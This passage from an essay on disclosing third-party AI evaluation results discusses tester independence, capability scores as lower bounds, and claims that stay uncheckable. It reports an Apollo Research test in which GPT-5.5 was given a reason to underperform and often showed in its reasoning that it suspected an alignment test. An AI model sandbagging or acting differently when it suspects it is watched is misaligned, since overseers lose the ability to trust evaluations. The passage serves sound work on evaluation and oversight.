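Adverse results come fifth because a developer can publish the first four groups on launch day, and a reader who knows the tester's name can ask whether there were any adverse results. They would be near the top if the order ignored how hard each disclosure is to make.

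A tester's confirmation has some value even when the tester depends on the developer for income, because signing puts the tester's own reputation at stake. Such a tester may well sign a summary that is more favorable than the evidence supports, but the payment disclosure would warn readers to treat the signature with more caution.

### Claims that stay uncheckable

Even complete disclosure cannot establish that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because a record of the attempts a tester made doesn't show what further attempts would have found. In the UK AISI hacking test that OpenAI cites, performance was still rising at the largest budget the institute tried. OpenAI recommends that evaluators describe such a score as a lower bound, because more effort might have raised it.

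A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 a reason to underperform by telling it that high scores might lead its developer to remove abilities or block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of those samples, and none of the comparison samples, its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test. An evaluator can report all of this accurately and still not know how the model would behave without that suspicion.

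A version number on a system card also doesn't prove which model is running on the company's servers. An auditor at AAL-2 could compare statistical patterns in the answers of the tested and deployed models, but an ordinary customer has no copy of the tested model to compare.

The set also describes one test at a time, so it doesn't show whether a developer commissioned several and reported only the most favourable. The developer could add how many tests it commissioned, but without advance registration, only someone with access to payment records, such as an auditor, could check that number.
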